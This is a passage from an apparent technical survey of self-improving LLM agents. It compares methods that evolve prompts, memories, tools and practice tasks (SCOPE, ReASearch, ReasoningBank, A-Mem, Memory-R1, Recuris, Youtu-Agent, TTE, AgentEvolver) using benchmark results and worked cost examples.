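GEPA edits the prompt only before deployment, and ACE only between tasks, so an agent that makes a mistake at step 1 of a 15-step task works through the other 14 steps with the same prompt. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) describes the harm this did in a web-research system. In 70 logged cases, an agent called `final_answer` when the tool's name was `final_answer_tool`. The error message listed the valid names, but the agent kept making the same mistake.

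SCOPE writes short guidelines while the task is still under way. After an error, a model reads the recent steps, the current prompt and the existing guidelines, and proposes two candidate rules of one to three lines each. It also looks for improvements after successful steps, such as combining several searches into one. In the main GAIA run, 61% of the guidelines came from steps without errors. A selector picks the better candidate, and a classifier rejects duplicates and decides how long the rule should last:

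- A *tactical* guideline applies only to the current task, for example that a certain column has missing values. SCOPE discards it when the task ends.
- A *strategic* guideline, such as always validating inputs, stays in the prompt for later tasks. The classifier must give it a confidence of at least 0.85, otherwise SCOPE treats it as tactical.

SCOPE's new guidelines take effect at the agent's next step. In one logged case, SCOPE accepted a guideline nine seconds after an error, and the agent's next step followed four seconds later. Each agent has its own guidelines, so advice for the web-browsing agent does not clutter the planner's prompt.

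Strategic guidelines also need maintenance because they accumulate from task to task. As soon as a category exceeds ten rules, even mid-task, a model reconciles contradictions, removes rules that a more general one covers, and merges similar ones. The model is again rewriting text, but only one category at a time. SCOPE does not test a guideline on other tasks before adding it.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 for planning and browsing and Gemini 2.5 Pro for search and analysis. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), GAIA (165 tasks that need several tools) and DeepSearch (research across several documents). Pei and colleagues adapted ACE to update after every step as well.

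| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA | DeepSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base system | 14.2% | 32.7% | 14.0% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 18.4% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| ACE | 23.7% | 38.2% | 23.0% |
| SCOPE | 38.6% | 57.0% | 32.0% |

These are pass@2 scores. SCOPE makes its two attempts with separately evolved prompts, one favouring efficiency and the other thoroughness. On GAIA, the two prompts scored 44.9% and 46.1% alone. A user who can't tell which of two answers is correct should expect something close to these lower figures, though both are still higher than the base system's score with two attempts. Pei and colleagues credit the last 10.9 points to the diversity of the two prompts. But that gain is measured from the 46.1% that one prompt scored in a single attempt, so part of it probably comes from simply trying twice.

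On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, SCOPE raised GPT-5-mini's score from 54.2% to 62.4%. Having a model reflect after each step without writing guidelines reached only 54.8%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. SCOPE also helped a stronger solver, GPT-5.4, which rose from 49.8% to 67.3% on GAIA.

The GAIA score depended on where the guidelines were placed and on the confidence threshold. The method scored 46.1% with guidelines in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, but 41.2% with guidelines in the user's message, even though agents made fewer errors there. Pei and colleagues suggest that agents followed the rules too literally when they were in the user's message and stopped early. Setting the confidence threshold at 0.95 or 0.50 cut the score by about 9 to 10 points. The threshold test used the same benchmark as the main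 result, so the best setting for another agent may well be different.

### ReASearch: an agent runs the search

GEPA's loop is fixed in code, whereas in Li and colleagues' ReASearch an evolver agent decides what to do at each turn. The agent has tools for drawing training examples, running the solver on any of them, and scoring a prompt on the validation set. It also has a Python interpreter for analysing results and a file where it records what worked, what failed and what to try next.

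In one run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent added three refinements to its best prompt at once, and the validation score fell by 3 points. It worked out that a narrower search command was missing files, went back to the earlier prompt and added only one sentence. The score rose from 63.6% to 71.2%. In a run on competition mathematics, the agent added problem-solving tips to the prompt. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was slightly lower than with the original prompt. The agent noted that such tips generalised badly and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

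Li and colleagues compared ReASearch with GEPA. Both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the edits and were allowed the same number of calls to the solver, which was GPT-4.1 mini for AIME 2025 and GPT-5 for Terminal-Bench. They then removed the evolver agent's memory (the lessons file and its record of earlier candidates) or its Python tools. The solver receives only a prompt in every case.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
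| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 46.00% | 35.56% |
| GEPA | 50.67% | 42.22% |
| ReASearch | 52.00% | 53.33% |
| ReASearch without memory | 49.33% | 48.15% |
| ReASearch without Python tools | 51.33% | 51.11% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences in that column mean little. ReASearch also beat GEPA by 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 1.8 on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. On both benchmarks, removing the memory hurt more than removing Python. Li and colleagues explain that the agent reads long trajectories when it edits prompts and easily loses its findings between rounds. Removing Python hurt more when the agent wrote programs to solve ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. The full system scored 50.0% on test cases, compared with 39.2% without memory and 32.5% without Python.

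The validation tool normally returns only an average score. When Li and colleagues also let the agent see the record of each validation example, its final AIME test score fell from 52% to around 50%. They attribute this to overfitting. An agent that can read the validation problems can write instructions tailored to them, and the validation score then no longer shows whether a prompt will work on new problems. Such a small drop on such a small test is weak evidence, but withholding the records takes no extra work. An evolver should read full trajectories from the tasks it learns from, but see only overall scores for the tasks used to choose which prompt to keep.

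### What a prompt can and cannot supply

Prompt edits are cheap. A full ReASearch run cost less than $20 in model fees. Developers can also edit prompts without access to the model's weights, as they do with GEPA. Prompt edits are easy to undo, since an engineer can restore the previous text or delete one entry from a playbook. Zhang and colleagues add that developers can therefore remove particular information for legal or privacy reasons.

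A prompt can also contain a good deal of technical knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for an AMD chip, with up to ten rounds of corrections. The code used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. Retrieving passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33%, and a single GEPA prompt raised it to 26.85% without retrieval. GEPA had optimised that prompt on the same problems, so the result does not show that the prompt would help with new ones.

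The effect of a prompt edit may be hard to predict, even though anyone can read the edit. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective, so that it searched for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 without contradicting the task. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which a reviewer would probably have thought pointless but harmless. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to end its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instructions.

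Editing the prompt can't give an agent a function that its environment lacks, such as access to a billing database. Like a memory note, a prompt also can't replace the log reader's tested parser, because the solver would still have to write the parsing code on every task. The code snippets in ACE's playbooks save some of that work, but the solver has to copy and adapt them correctly each time.

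## Editing only the memory

The solver reads its whole prompt on every task, so an instruction takes up space even when it is irrelevant. A memory can hold thousands of entries because the solver normally sees only the few retrieved for the current task. Memory therefore suits facts, users' preferences and lessons about particular situations. It also adds a new way for the agent to fail, since retrieval may miss an entry the solver needs.

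### Storing lessons by a fixed rule

The simplest systems follow the same procedure after every task. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a language model turns a web agent's trajectories into *workflows*, which are routines for recurring jobs. A workflow consists of a goal and a list of steps, each with a description of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model extracts parts of tasks and replaces specific values with placeholders. For example, it can keep the search steps from an order for dry cat food and replace "dry cat food" with `{product-name}`.

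The workflows can come from human-annotated examples or from the agent's own attempts that a language model classifies as successful. The system keeps a separate set for each website and puts the whole set in the prompt, much like an ACE playbook. New workflows can build on old ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, and later used those steps in a workflow to find its zip code.

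On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, GPT-4 with these workflows solved 35.5% of tasks. The best earlier agent without site-specific human help solved 23.5%, and one with 14 expert-written workflows solved 33.0%. When a simple program extracted the workflows instead of the language model, by removing duplicate and invalid action sequences, GPT-4 solved 35.6%. The gain on this benchmark seems to come mostly from reusing action sequences that worked, however the system writes them down.

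Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store short pieces of advice instead of routines, and they learn from failures too. Their system works as follows:

1. After each task, a judge (the same model as the solver) decides whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
2. The model writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Successes yield strategies, and failures yield mistakes to avoid.
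3. The system appends the items to the store along with an embedding of the task, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It never merges or deletes anything.
4. For a new task, the system finds the past task with the closest embedding and adds that task's items to the system prompt. The solver has to consider whether each item is relevant before it acts.

In one test, a shopper asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the wrong date. With ReasoningBank, it used a hint from an earlier task to find the full order history.

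Ouyang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on 684 WebArena tasks. All the memory systems used the same retrieval method, so they differed only in what they stored.

| What the memory stores | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Whole past trajectories | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
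| ReasoningBank's advice | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

On the shopping tasks, learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5% to 49.7% but lowered the workflow system's from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because a failed attempt can provide a useful warning but is a poor routine to copy. Making five attempts at each task and comparing them before writing the advice raised ReasoningBank's single-attempt score further, to 53.0%.

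### How a store fills with noise

A memory store that never deletes entries also keeps the wrong ones. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's judge was right about 72.7% of attempts, so more than a quarter of the lessons started from a wrong label. These errors did surprisingly little harm. In simulations, success rates were similar for judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

Retrieving too much hurt performance more. The agent solved 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory and 49.7% when it retrieved items from the most similar past task. With items from two, three and four past tasks, the score fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the additional items introduced conflicts or noise.

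Similarity also doesn't show whether an entry is still true. Suppose the log reader has fifty old notes that mention `latency_ms` and one new note about `timing.total_ms`. A question about latency resembles all of them, so the system may well retrieve an outdated one. The problem gets worse as the store grows. *Agent Workflow Memory*'s store grows with the number of distinct routines, as *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out, while ReasoningBank's grows with every task.

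With a newer model, GPT-5.2, both systems sometimes did worse than an agent without memory. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on τ²-Bench with ReAct, a basic agent that alternates reasoning and actions.

| System | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, no memory | 52.6% | 66.0% | 53.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1% | 66.0% | 39.5% |
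| ReasoningBank | 59.7% | 70.0% | 37.7% |

The whole loss came from telecom. On MultiWOZ, another benchmark of customer conversations, both systems beat ReAct easily. Du and colleagues argue that a lesson such as "transfer the user to a human" is too vague to prevent the failure from recurring. An agent may already have that instruction and still not call the transfer tool. Their system stores the condition that triggers a lesson, the action to take, and a graph of how the procedure should continue. It averaged 83.1% on τ²-Bench.

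A retrieved lesson can also mislead an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, examines 76 tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory. Across five memory systems, manual inspection found 115 failures on these tasks in which memory had visibly influenced the wrong decision or edit. Agents tended to reuse an old solution without checking it against the current task. Some applied it to the wrong component or changed more code than the task needed, and others kept following it despite later evidence against it.

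### A-Mem: notes that revise earlier notes

One remedy is to let a model reorganise the store as new information arrives. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, borrow from the Zettelkasten method, a way of keeping linked index cards. Each note in their system is a set of seven parts:

m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L}

Here c is the original text, t the time, K the keywords, G the tags, X a short description of the context, e an embedding of all the text, and L the links to other notes. A language model writes K, G and X. A new note then goes through two more stages:

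- **Linking.** The system compares the new note's embedding with every other note's and takes the k closest. A language model reads these candidates and decides which ones to link.
- **Revision.** For each of the k neighbours, the model decides whether the new note changes its meaning, and if so rewrites its description, keywords or tags.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a single model call does both in the released code. When the log format changes, for example, the model could mark the old note as applying only to earlier logs after reading the new note about `timing.total_ms`. The old note's original text stays the same, so the agent can still use it for last month's files.

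Xu and colleagues tested A-Mem on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations that span many sessions. The table gives GPT-4o mini's F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Multi-hop questions require information from several sessions.

| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | Unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
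| Full conversation in the prompt | 25.0 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 40.4 | 69.2 |
| A-Mem without links or revision | 9.7 | 24.6 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| A-Mem with links only | 21.4 | 31.2 | 10.1 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| A-Mem | 27.0 | 45.9 | 12.1 | 44.7 | 50.0 |

Links accounted for most of the improvement over plain notes on every type of question except multi-hop, where revision helped more. A-Mem used about 2,500 tokens per question, compared with 16,900 for the full conversation. But the full conversation worked much better for recognising unanswerable questions, and with the stronger GPT-4o it also scored higher on open-domain questions (61.6 against 48.4). A-Mem's clearest advantages are therefore its low token use and its answers to multi-hop questions. A-Mem doesn't test its revisions, so a wrong one can make an old note harder to find.

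### Training a controller to add, update and delete

A-Mem relies on a general-purpose model's judgement, which can be poor. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a man who mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained model took the second statement as a contradiction, so it deleted the memory of Buddy and added one of Scout. The correct edit was to update the first memory to include both dogs.

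Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that edits the memory. The controller reads a new piece of information and the related memories, then chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry or do nothing, and writes any new text. A second model, which is not trained at this stage, answers a question using the resulting memory. The reward r is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the right edit.

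In the better of the two versions, the controller tries a group of edits from the same starting point. Training favours each edit according to its advantage over the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the question is how many dogs the man has, and only one of four edits leads to the answer "2 dogs". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful edit has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The controller becomes more likely to make the successful edit. If all four edits fail, their rewards are equal and the controller learns nothing from that question.

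Yan and colleagues trained on 152 LoCoMo questions and tested on 1,307 others. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column shows a language-model judge's ratings of the answers. Mem0 is a memory system in which an untrained model chooses among the same four operations.

| Method | F1 | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-Mem | 29.2 | 44.8 |
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 |
| Models trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.8 | 58.8 |
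| Memory-R1 | 45.0 | 62.7 |

Imitating GPT-5 produced most of the gain, and it beat the version of Memory-R1 that used a different learning algorithm. Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model to pick out the useful entries from 60 retrieved memories, so the table doesn't separate out how much of the improvement came from better edits.

Later controllers get more information from each training example. *Fine-Mem* (2026) generates questions about each chunk of input and credits the steps that supplied the evidence for an answer. *DeltaMem* (2026) bases 80% of the reward on how the resulting memory compares with a target version.

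The value of each operation depends on the task. In *AtomMem* (2026), removing the update operation lowered scores on every benchmark, while removing deletion had little effect because the facts rarely conflicted. Both operations became more important when the number of entries was limited. A store for the log reader would probably need deletion too, since some of its facts expire.

Training changes the controller's weights, but the solver's weights can stay fixed. *Uni-Mem* (2026), for example, gives its controller tools to search, create, update and delete memories for a separate answering model.

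### Recuris: repairing one part of the memory

A controller can correct an entry but not a faulty rule for when to retrieve it. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, present Recuris, which can edit four components:

- *Skills* cover jobs such as exchanging an item.
- The *working-memory specification* defines how the agent tracks its goals during a task. Each goal is pending, done or blocked.
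- The *invocation policy* decides when to show the solver a skill, and which one.
- *Checkers* decide whether a tool's result is enough evidence to mark a goal as done.

The last two would usually count as control code, so Recuris is a memory-only method only in a broad sense.

In one τ²-Bench task, a customer wants to return three items and exchange an e-reader. An ordinary agent said it would take care of everything, but never called the return or exchange tool. Recuris keeps both goals pending until it has a matching receipt for each. When the solver drafts a call that would change the database, the harness holds the call back, shows the solver the skill for that tool, and lets it redraft the call.

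#### Assigning the failure

Recuris records more than an ordinary trajectory, logging the state of the goals, the skills it showed the solver, the action, the result and the checkers' decisions at each step. A fixed evolver reads this record and assigns each failure to the component where a repair seems most likely to help. If the solver had the wrong procedure, the evolver edits the skills. If the working memory omitted a goal, it edits the specification, and if the right skill arrived too late, it edits the invocation policy. If a checker accepted a false completion, it repairs the checker. One failed run can lead to edits in several components.

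To test the diagnosis, Yu and colleagues planted faults in the first three components and asked a model to name the faulty one. It was right 13.0% of the time when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% with the ordinary trajectory and 64.8% with the full record. Always naming the same component would have scored 33.3%. With the ordinary trajectory, the model never identified a fault in the invocation policy, because a transcript doesn't show that a skill failed to appear. Evolvers for memory therefore need logs of what the harness retrieved and when.

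#### Accepting the edit

Recuris accepts a memory edit only if it fixes the failures that prompted it and keeps any harm within a preset limit on a separate development set, which includes tasks the current memory already solves. Otherwise, Recuris leaves the memory unchanged.

For the retail part of τ²-Bench, the evolver learned from 16 tasks, the acceptance test used 12 and the final evaluation used the remaining 86. On those 86 tasks, the mid-sized model that had produced the failures scored 54.1% with the starting memory and between 63.1% and 71.5% with the edited memories that the agent could retrieve. One other version had a broken link to its skills, so the agent never retrieved them, and its gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

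The edited retail memory also helped models that were not used to produce it. Claude Opus 5 solved 87.9% of the 114 retail tasks with the memory and 72.4% without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.1% with it and 58.3% without it. These tasks include the 28 used for editing and acceptance. Recuris improved the score in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. In 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

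Most of the retail gain came from tracking goals. Yu and colleagues took one edited memory and removed parts of it:

| What the agent had | Retail tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Neither skills nor working memory | 58.1% |
| Skills only | 60.1% |
| Working memory only | 82.0% |
| Both, with all the tool skills in the prompt at every turn | 65.6% |
| Both, with the invocation policy choosing the skill | 83.6% |

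Neither gain from adding skills was statistically significant, and showing the solver every skill at every turn seriously hurt its performance. These results strongly support controlling when the solver sees a lesson, but they are only weak evidence that collecting more lessons helps.

The acceptance test was also too noisy to detect small harms. It used 10 to 14 development tasks, on which two runs with the same memory could differ by about 12 points. In a separate run, the researchers accepted every edit that repaired its source tasks, including two that the development set would have rejected. All three resulting memories still beat the starting memory by 14.5 to 18.0 points on the 86 test tasks. Over eight accepted edits, Recuris added 51 skills, revised two and deleted none, leaving 17 pairs of near-duplicates.

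Recuris had much less to learn from unrelated tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, thirteen runs produced no edit that passed the acceptance test. Yu and colleagues then let the agent make up to four attempts at each task, with the evolver updating the memory after each failure. The agent solved 53 of 87 tasks, against 51 when it retried with the same memory, a difference that chance could easily explain.

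*MemScope* (2026) extends this approach to the memory system's own code. Its evolver replaces small pieces of the code and records the suspected cause, the expected effect and the risk. Later evolvers can look up whether a repair worked and whether it broke tasks that used to succeed.

### When a stored lesson does not help

An engineer can find out where a memory system loses information by replacing its parts with perfect ones. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a test in which the agent first uses its own notes and retrieval, then its own notes with perfect retrieval, and finally the correct information given directly. If accuracy in these conditions were 50%, 70% and 85%, retrieval errors would account for 20 points of lost accuracy and poor notes for 15. The agent would lose the remaining 15 points by failing to use correct information properly.

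Poor notes are easiest to fix while the original conversation is still available. *MemMA* (2026) writes test questions about each session, tries to answer them from the new memory, and uses any failures to repair the memory before saving it permanently. This provides a quick check on each memory edit, but the evidence so far comes only from LoCoMo, and conversations divide into sessions more neatly than many other tasks.

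Retrieval can also happen at the wrong time. A search at the start of a task can miss information needed for problems that arise later, while searching at every step gives the solver too much text. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to decide when to search. During training, the system replays the beginning of a task, then continues both with and without a search. It rewards the search only if it leads to a better result or a shorter route. On SciWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, the trained agent solved 73.5% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative, which combined training with written reflections.

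The same 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.0% of those tasks without training. It solved 1.0% with Agent Workflow Memory and 3.0% with Mem0, so a store of lessons is of little use to a model that can't yet act on them. *OPD-Evolver* (2026) addresses this by combining quick memory updates with slower training. It uses task outcomes to estimate which memories helped, then uses the model's own attempts to train it to use and maintain memory better. The trained abilities carried over to new environments, but the training requires access to the model's weights.

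Another option is to store the lesson as a function, like the log reader's parser. When Wang and colleagues turned their workflows into functions, the share of correct steps on the web benchmark Mind2Web rose from 45.1% to 46.4%, but agents called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks. Some functions were also too rigid. One for booking flights entered "New York" and went on to its next step without handling the list of nearby airports that had appeared.

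## Generating new tools and new training tasks

Better prompts and memories help an agent use the functions it has, but they don't supply missing ones. A meta-agent, which is an agent that builds parts for another agent, can write the missing functions as new tools. Other meta-agents invent practice tasks, and reinforcement learning on those tasks changes the weights of the agent that solves them, called the solver. The difference matters for maintenance because an engineer can read, test and delete a tool file, while what the solver learns from practice tasks is stored in its weights.

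### Youtu-Agent: from a request to a working agent

*Youtu-Agent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from Tencent that builds a whole agent from a short description of what the user wants. The framework produces a settings file in YAML, a plain-text format. The file specifies the agent's environment (such as a web browser or an isolated machine for running code), its tools, its instructions, and the component that trims old text from its context.

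In the simpler of two modes, Workflow mode, the system always goes through the same four stages:

1. A language model turns the request into technical requirements.
2. The system searches its library for suitable tools. If one is missing, a model writes it in Python, along with documentation and unit tests.
3. A model writes the agent's instructions to suit the task and the tools.
4. The system assembles the YAML file.

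In Meta-Agent mode, an agent decides for itself when to search the library, create a tool, ask the user a question or write the settings file. In one example, a user wanted a summary of the day's trending papers on multi-agent systems, along with the PDFs. The meta-agent found an existing tool for downloading papers but none for listing each day's new ones. A subagent looked up the documentation for a suitable web service and wrote `fetch_daily_papers`, which takes a date and returns the details of that day's papers. The meta-agent then listed both tools in the settings file.

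Shi and colleagues found no established benchmark for this kind of work, so they wrote 80 requests, ranging from simple lookups to multi-step automation. They talked to each agent to judge whether it had completed its task.

| What they checked | Workflow mode | Meta-Agent mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The settings file is valid | 100% | 98.75% |
| The new tools run and do what they should | 81.25% | 82.50% |
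| The agent completes the task | 65.00% | 68.75% |

The gap between the modes in the last row is only three requests, too small to favour either. The drop from the second row to the third is more informative. If all the percentages are out of 80, at least 11 agents in each mode had working tools and still failed. Unit tests can easily miss such failures because the same model writes the tests and the code. If it misunderstands the request, it will build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass.

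Agents built on the framework also scored 71.47% on WebWalkerQA, a set of 680 questions that require navigating real websites, and 72.8% on the text-only part of GAIA. Both runs used open DeepSeek-V3 models with general-purpose tools such as web search and page crawling. These results show that the framework can support a capable agent, but they are not evidence about the tools its meta-agent writes.

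### Test-Time Tool Evolution: writing tools while solving

Youtu-Agent writes tools before the agent starts work, so it has to predict what the agent will need. That is difficult in science, where one problem may call for a formula that no earlier problem used. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, have the agent write tools as the need arises. Their method, Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE), can start with an empty library. It handles each problem as follows:

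1. A model splits the problem into small computations.
2. For each one, the system searches the library for a tool with a similar description and reuses the closest match if it is similar enough.
3. Otherwise, a model writes a new function. The system checks its syntax, runs it, and checks that it makes sense for the scientific domain. If the function fails, the system doesn't store it, and the agent falls back on reasoning or a one-off program.
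4. A model breaks a successful new tool into its smallest reusable functions. The system adds each of these to the library unless its similarity to an existing tool exceeds 0.8.
5. If the library grows beyond 500 tools, the system removes the least used.

One test problem asks for the molar mass of a gas with a density of 1.23 kg/m³ at 330 K and 20 kPa. The library already had tools for converting the units and for the final multiplication, but none for the volume of one mole. The model wrote one that computes

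V = RT/P = 8.314 × 330 / 20,000 ≈ 0.1372 m³, or 137.2 litres.

At 1.23 grams per litre, one mole weighs about 169 grams, which is the correct answer. Without tools, the model answered 76.9.

The main experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo on three benchmarks of science problems. The third row shows the best result among three earlier tool-using methods on each benchmark.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
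| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| A one-off program for each problem | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| Best earlier method with tools | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| TTE | 45% | 30% | 62% |

SciEvo is the least independent of these tests, because Lu and colleagues used TTE to build it. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model. Current models make fewer mistakes in short calculations, so a library of formulas would probably help them less.

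#### Unused and duplicate tools

How often an agent reuses its tools depends heavily on how repetitive the problems are. On SciEvo, 99% of TTE's tools had at least one recorded use and 41% had at least ten. On SciEval, the figures were 48% and 5%. Lu and colleagues started TTE with a library of materials-science tools and gave it chemistry problems. Accuracy was 56.1% with the old tools alone and 59.5% when TTE could add new ones, but only 24% of the new tools had a recorded use.

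A large tool library can even make the agent less accurate. The small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 30.1% of the materials problems without tools. When it searched for tools using the whole question, it solved 35.8% with a library of 100 tools, 27.4% with 250 and 24.0% with 500. Searching separately for each small computation worked better, but accuracy still fell from 43.3% with 100 tools to 33.4% with 500. Accuracy didn't fall in every case; GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, improved on physics as the library grew.

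Lu and colleagues explain that similar tools make the right one harder to select. Two gas calculators with slightly different assumptions have nearly identical descriptions, so a model given both has to distinguish them by those assumptions. The duplicate check in step 4 can't fully solve this problem, because it may accept two differently worded versions of the same function or reject a necessary function that resembles an existing one. When it rejects a necessary function, TTE also increases the existing tool's usage count, which makes that tool less likely to be removed later.

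### Merging repeated actions into one

A meta-agent can also build a tool entirely from actions the agent already has. A smartphone agent, for instance, may tap a search box, type a phrase and tap a button many times a day, and must decide on each step every time. *AppAgentX* (2025) describes an agent that looks for such repeated sequences in its trajectories. A language model then writes a "shortcut" that records when to use it and which low-level actions it replaces. *EvoSOP* (2026) likewise merges repeated low-level actions into one procedure.

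If A is the set of basic actions and ã is a new shortcut, the agent's choices become A ∪ {ã}. The basic actions stay available, so the agent can still work step by step when the shortcut doesn't fit.

A shortcut saves the agent decisions but doesn't let it do anything it couldn't do before. It can also be too rigid, like Wang and colleagues' flight-booking function. It is safer for the shortcut to check the screen after each action and return control to the agent if something unexpected appears.

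### When a tool pays for itself

Writing a tool costs tokens once. After that, the agent spends a few more whenever it reads the tool's description or calls it. Suppose the log reader spends 4,000 tokens per task writing and debugging parsing code. A stored parser would cost 60,000 tokens to write and test, 200 tokens per task for its description in the prompt, and 300 tokens per call. (All these figures are invented, and they treat every token as equally expensive.) If every task needs the parser, it saves 4,000 − 200 − 300 = 3,500 tokens each time. It has paid for itself once the number of tasks exceeds

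60,000 / 3,500 ≈ 17.1,

which means on the 18th task. If each attempt to write the tool works only 81.25% of the time, as in Youtu-Agent's Workflow mode, the expected cost of getting a working parser rises to about 73,800 tokens, and it pays for itself on the 22nd task.

The calculation changes a great deal when only some tasks need the tool, because the agent reads the description every time:

| Share of tasks that need the parser | Average saving per task | Tasks needed to break even |
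| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3,500 tokens | 18 |
| 50% | 1,650 tokens | 37 |
| 10% | 170 tokens | 353 |
| 5% | −15 tokens | Never |

Retrieving only the descriptions that seem relevant reduces this overhead, but the agent may then retrieve the wrong tool, as happened with TTE's larger libraries.

A tested tool can also make fewer mistakes, which the calculation should include. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey (Xu, Li et al., 2026), gives the general objective as the task reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the weight given to cost. Suppose a wrong latency figure does as much harm as spending 20,000 tokens, and the parser cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%. That adds 0.04 × 20,000 = 800 tokens to the saving per task, so a parser that every task needs would break even on the 14th task instead of the 18th. But if the log format keeps changing, and the parser needs a repair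 that uses many tokens after every ten tasks, it might never break even.

### AgentEvolver: practice tasks from exploration

An agent can have all the right tools and still fail because the model chooses badly among them or loses track of a long task. *Towards AGI* (Kar, Zonunpuia and Ralte, 2026) proposes an agent that first attempts a task with its existing tools and then asks for a new one. If it still fails, the system trains a copy of the agent, which replaces the original only if it performs better on validation tasks.

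Training requires tasks and a way to score them, but a new software environment usually comes with neither. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to produce both. The system, from Alibaba, has three parts: self-questioning, self-navigating and self-attributing.

#### Self-questioning: writing the tasks

The process starts with a short profile of the environment, which lists the things in it, their properties and the available operations. A model, with its settings adjusted to make its choices more varied, then explores the environment broadly before following the more promising routes.

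Next, a model reads the record of the exploration and writes a task that a user might plausibly set, along with a reference solution based on the steps the explorer took. For example, if the explorer opened a playlist and added up the lengths of its songs, the task could be to find the playlist's total length. Because the system has the solution before it writes the task, it can set tasks that the solver can't yet do.

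Two filters remove tasks that are too similar in wording or meaning to earlier ones. The system also runs each reference solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails. This catches many unsolvable tasks, although a solution can run without errors and still answer a slightly different question.

A judge model scores each attempt by comparing it with the reference solution. It gives zero if the attempt includes irrelevant or needlessly repeated steps, and otherwise gives partial credit for partial progress. Training on the same tasks barely improved the agent when a simple judge scored attempts without these rules or the reference solution.

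#### Self-navigating: learning from notes, then removing them

AgentEvolver also keeps a memory of short notes, each with a condition and some advice, such as checking a function's documentation before calling it for the first time. During training, half of the attempts at each task have relevant notes in the prompt and half don't. Before updating the weights, the system deletes the notes from the record of each attempt, so the model learns to follow the advice without needing to read it.

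An action that was likely with the notes in view may be very unlikely once they are deleted, and the training method normally limits how much one update can raise the probability of such an action. AgentEvolver therefore loosens this limit for guided attempts that did better than average.

Zhai and colleagues compared several ways of using the notes with Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They averaged the scores over development tasks from the benchmarks AppWorld and BFCL v3, the latter of which tests function calls over several turns of conversation.

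| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No training, no notes | 25.2% |
| No training, notes in the prompt | 30.9% |
| Training without notes | 57.2% |
| Training with notes, ordinary limit | 56.7% |
| Training with notes, looser limit | 65.0% |

Training helped this model far more than adding the notes to its prompt did, and the trained versions were tested without the notes. Stronger models may gain less because they already handle many of these tasks.

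#### Self-attributing: credit for single steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so it also rewards the pointless steps in a successful attempt. In AgentEvolver, a judge model reads the whole attempt, including its final score, and labels each step GOOD or BAD. A step in a successful attempt is BAD if it was irrelevant or harmful, while a step in a failed attempt is GOOD only if it corrected or reduced an error.

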